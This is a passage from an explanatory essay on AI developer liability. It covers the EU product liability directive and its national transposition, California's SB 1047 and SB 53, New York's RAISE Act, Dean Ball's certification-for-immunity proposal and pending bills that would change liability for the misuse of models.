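Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. By late summer, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve other states had drafts and seven had taken only initial steps. The firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

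Germany's parliament scheduled a vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the governing coalition announced that week that the bill had passed (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The new rules cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria was late. Its consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but the government still had no bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

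If a state has missed the deadline, a victim generally cannot sue a private company under the directive itself. Courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay.

The EU has no matching law on careless AI developers. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but it later withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for a new attempt. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were divided in late October over reviving separate AI liability rules.

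### SB 1047 and copies outside the developer's control

American legislators have focused on developers' safety practices. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, came closest to a statutory duty of care. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. It targeted "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It probably would not have covered a shooting like the one at Tumbler Ridge.

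Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to shut it down promptly. The final text limited this requirement to training and to copies the developer controlled. Without that limit, publishing weights lawfully would have been almost impossible.

The bill's duty of care had no such limit. Before release, a developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Derivatives included unmodified copies and copies that other people had fine-tuned cheaply. The developer could not have released the model if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. Publishing the weights would therefore have relieved a developer of the duty to shut down downloaded copies, but, consistent with the risk-creation theory, the developer would still have had to consider beforehand what people might do with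 them.

Under SB 1047, a person who fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new one only after spending more than $10 million and using a large amount of computing power. The EU bases its threshold on danger. Where safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the hazard.

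Removing a model's refusals can be cheap, so SB 1047 would have left the original developer responsible for copies altered in that way. The EU's test could shift responsibility to the person who altered the model only if the original developer had not foreseen the alteration. A developer that carefully tests what happens when people retrain its model may therefore find it harder to shift responsibility to someone who does so, because the tests may show that it foresaw the change.

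In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) explain why it is hard to rely on either original developers or modifiers alone to manage the risks of modified models. Modifiers are numerous and varied, and may know too little about the original model to manage the risk. Original developers cannot predict every modification, and strict duties might make them too restrictive. The paper still recommends that any rules for original developers include some duty to reduce the risks from modification, with targeted rules for modifiers who can still raise the danger to an unacceptable level. This approach is closer to SB 1047 than to a rule that ends a developer's responsibility when it no longer controls the model.

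Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings. The policy writer Dean Ball calls the bill "a tort liability bill" in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. The label fits its standard of reasonable care, but only the state's attorney general could have sued over a breach of the safety duties, so neither the patient nor the hospital would have had a claim under the bill.

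### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California tried again with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. Developers that have annual revenues above $500 million and build the most advanced models must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

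Developers choose the safeguards in their plans, so SB 53 mainly requires them to do what they said they would. Unlike New York's gun statute, it does not require reasonable controls over customers. It resembles the undertaking theory, but without the need to prove reliance or increased danger. SB 53 provides no compensation for victims, though a victim could still use a developer's failure to follow its plan as evidence of carelessness in an ordinary negligence suit.

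SB 53 covers hosted and open-weight models alike, because its definition of deployment includes letting other people copy or modify a model. The plan it requires must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft, but the Act does not stop a developer from releasing them deliberately. A developer that explains it will have no means of monitoring users could still comply.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer would have been responsible for harm from another person's crime only if its activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the crime was a foreseeable result, and better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The developer's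 ability to prevent harm therefore mattered only if it had contributed to that harm, and this ability included precautions before release as well as later control.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amended version drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases and requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it neither gives victims a right to sue nor sets different rules for open weights.

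### Trading certification for protection from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify AI developers who meet a heightened standard of care. Developers who chose to take part would be protected from tort liability for their users' misuse. Several bodies would compete, so that different approaches could be tried. Each would examine the whole company rather than a particular model, because developers now change their models almost weekly.

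Ball supports this partly because he thinks lawsuits are a poor way to prevent disasters. In the Hyperdimensional essay, he writes that the cost of a catastrophe is so extreme that managers tend to disregard the risk, and that in ordinary tort cases only the luckiest claimants win large sums. A certifier could require precautions before anyone was hurt.

The plan is harder to apply to open-weight models. Ball lists usage monitoring among the safeguards that a governance system might encourage, but concedes that open-weight developers often cannot monitor use and cannot guarantee the other safeguards. Ball thinks the benefits of open models probably outweighed their added risks in 2025, but leaves the decision about future models to the governance system. If certifiers required monitoring, only developers of hosted models could qualify for the protection, which would give developers a reason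 to keep control. Certifiers could instead accept testing before release, and developers that had given up control could then qualify too.

The most serious objection to Ball's plan is that it could leave injured third parties without compensation. A customer might accept limits on the right to sue in exchange for using a model, but the patient in the hospital agreed to nothing, and she could lose her claim against the only party likely to have the money to compensate her. The Hyperdimensional essay favoured letting developers and customers divide risks by contract. A reader responded that the central question was what a careless developer owes an injured third party with whom it has no contract. The essay suggests that contracts could provide compensation for bystanders, but bystanders would have no part in negotiating them.

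Certification is also weak evidence of how a company will treat a particular user. A developer might pass an audit and, months later, ignore a warning like Jane Doe's. If the protection covered her claim, the developer would be excused in the situation where it had the most control and the easiest precaution to take. A narrower law could protect certified developers from claims over misuse they had no specific reason to suspect, but leave them liable for ignoring a credible warning about a particular person.

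Competition between certifiers could make matters worse, because developers might choose the most lenient one. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, and the government would supervise the certifiers. But officials would have to recognise a lax certifier before an accident exposed it, which is difficult if the government relies on private bodies because it lacks technical expertise.

The Hyperdimensional essay also considers a milder scheme that would protect companies from liability if they met industry best practices, while others could still sell their models and rely on insurance. Ball mainly worries that courts and legislators would gradually erode the protection. American courts usually treat compliance with an industry standard as evidence of reasonable care, not as a complete defence. Keeping that rule would reward developers for good practices without denying the patient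 a trial.

### Bills that would change liability for misuse

Legislators and the White House have proposed changes in both directions.

| Proposal | Effect on developers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813, California | Some protection in injury suits for developers certified by private bodies | Introduced in 2025; not passed that year |
| SB 3444, Illinois | No liability for critical harms, on certain conditions | Introduced in 2026; pending in April |
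| AI LEAD Act, US Congress | AI systems become products under federal law, and injured people can sue over careless design or missing warnings | Introduced in September 2025; lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first |
| White House legislative recommendations | States could not penalise developers for other people's unlawful conduct with their models | Published in March 2026; would need an act of Congress |

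The Illinois bill would protect a developer from claims over the largest disasters if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety plan and a transparency report. This is worse for the public than Ball's proposal, because a developer could qualify without an outside body first checking its precautions. A developer that carelessly skipped an important test could still be protected, whether or not it could have cut off the user.

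The effect of the White House proposal would depend on how Congress wrote it. A ban on state penalties might cover only fines and regulatory orders. If it also covered damages in negligence suits, it could defeat claims like those over Tumbler Ridge, which rely mainly on California's judge-made law. Developers would then have an immunity resembling the one Congress gave gun makers in 2005, and victims could sue only if an exception applied.
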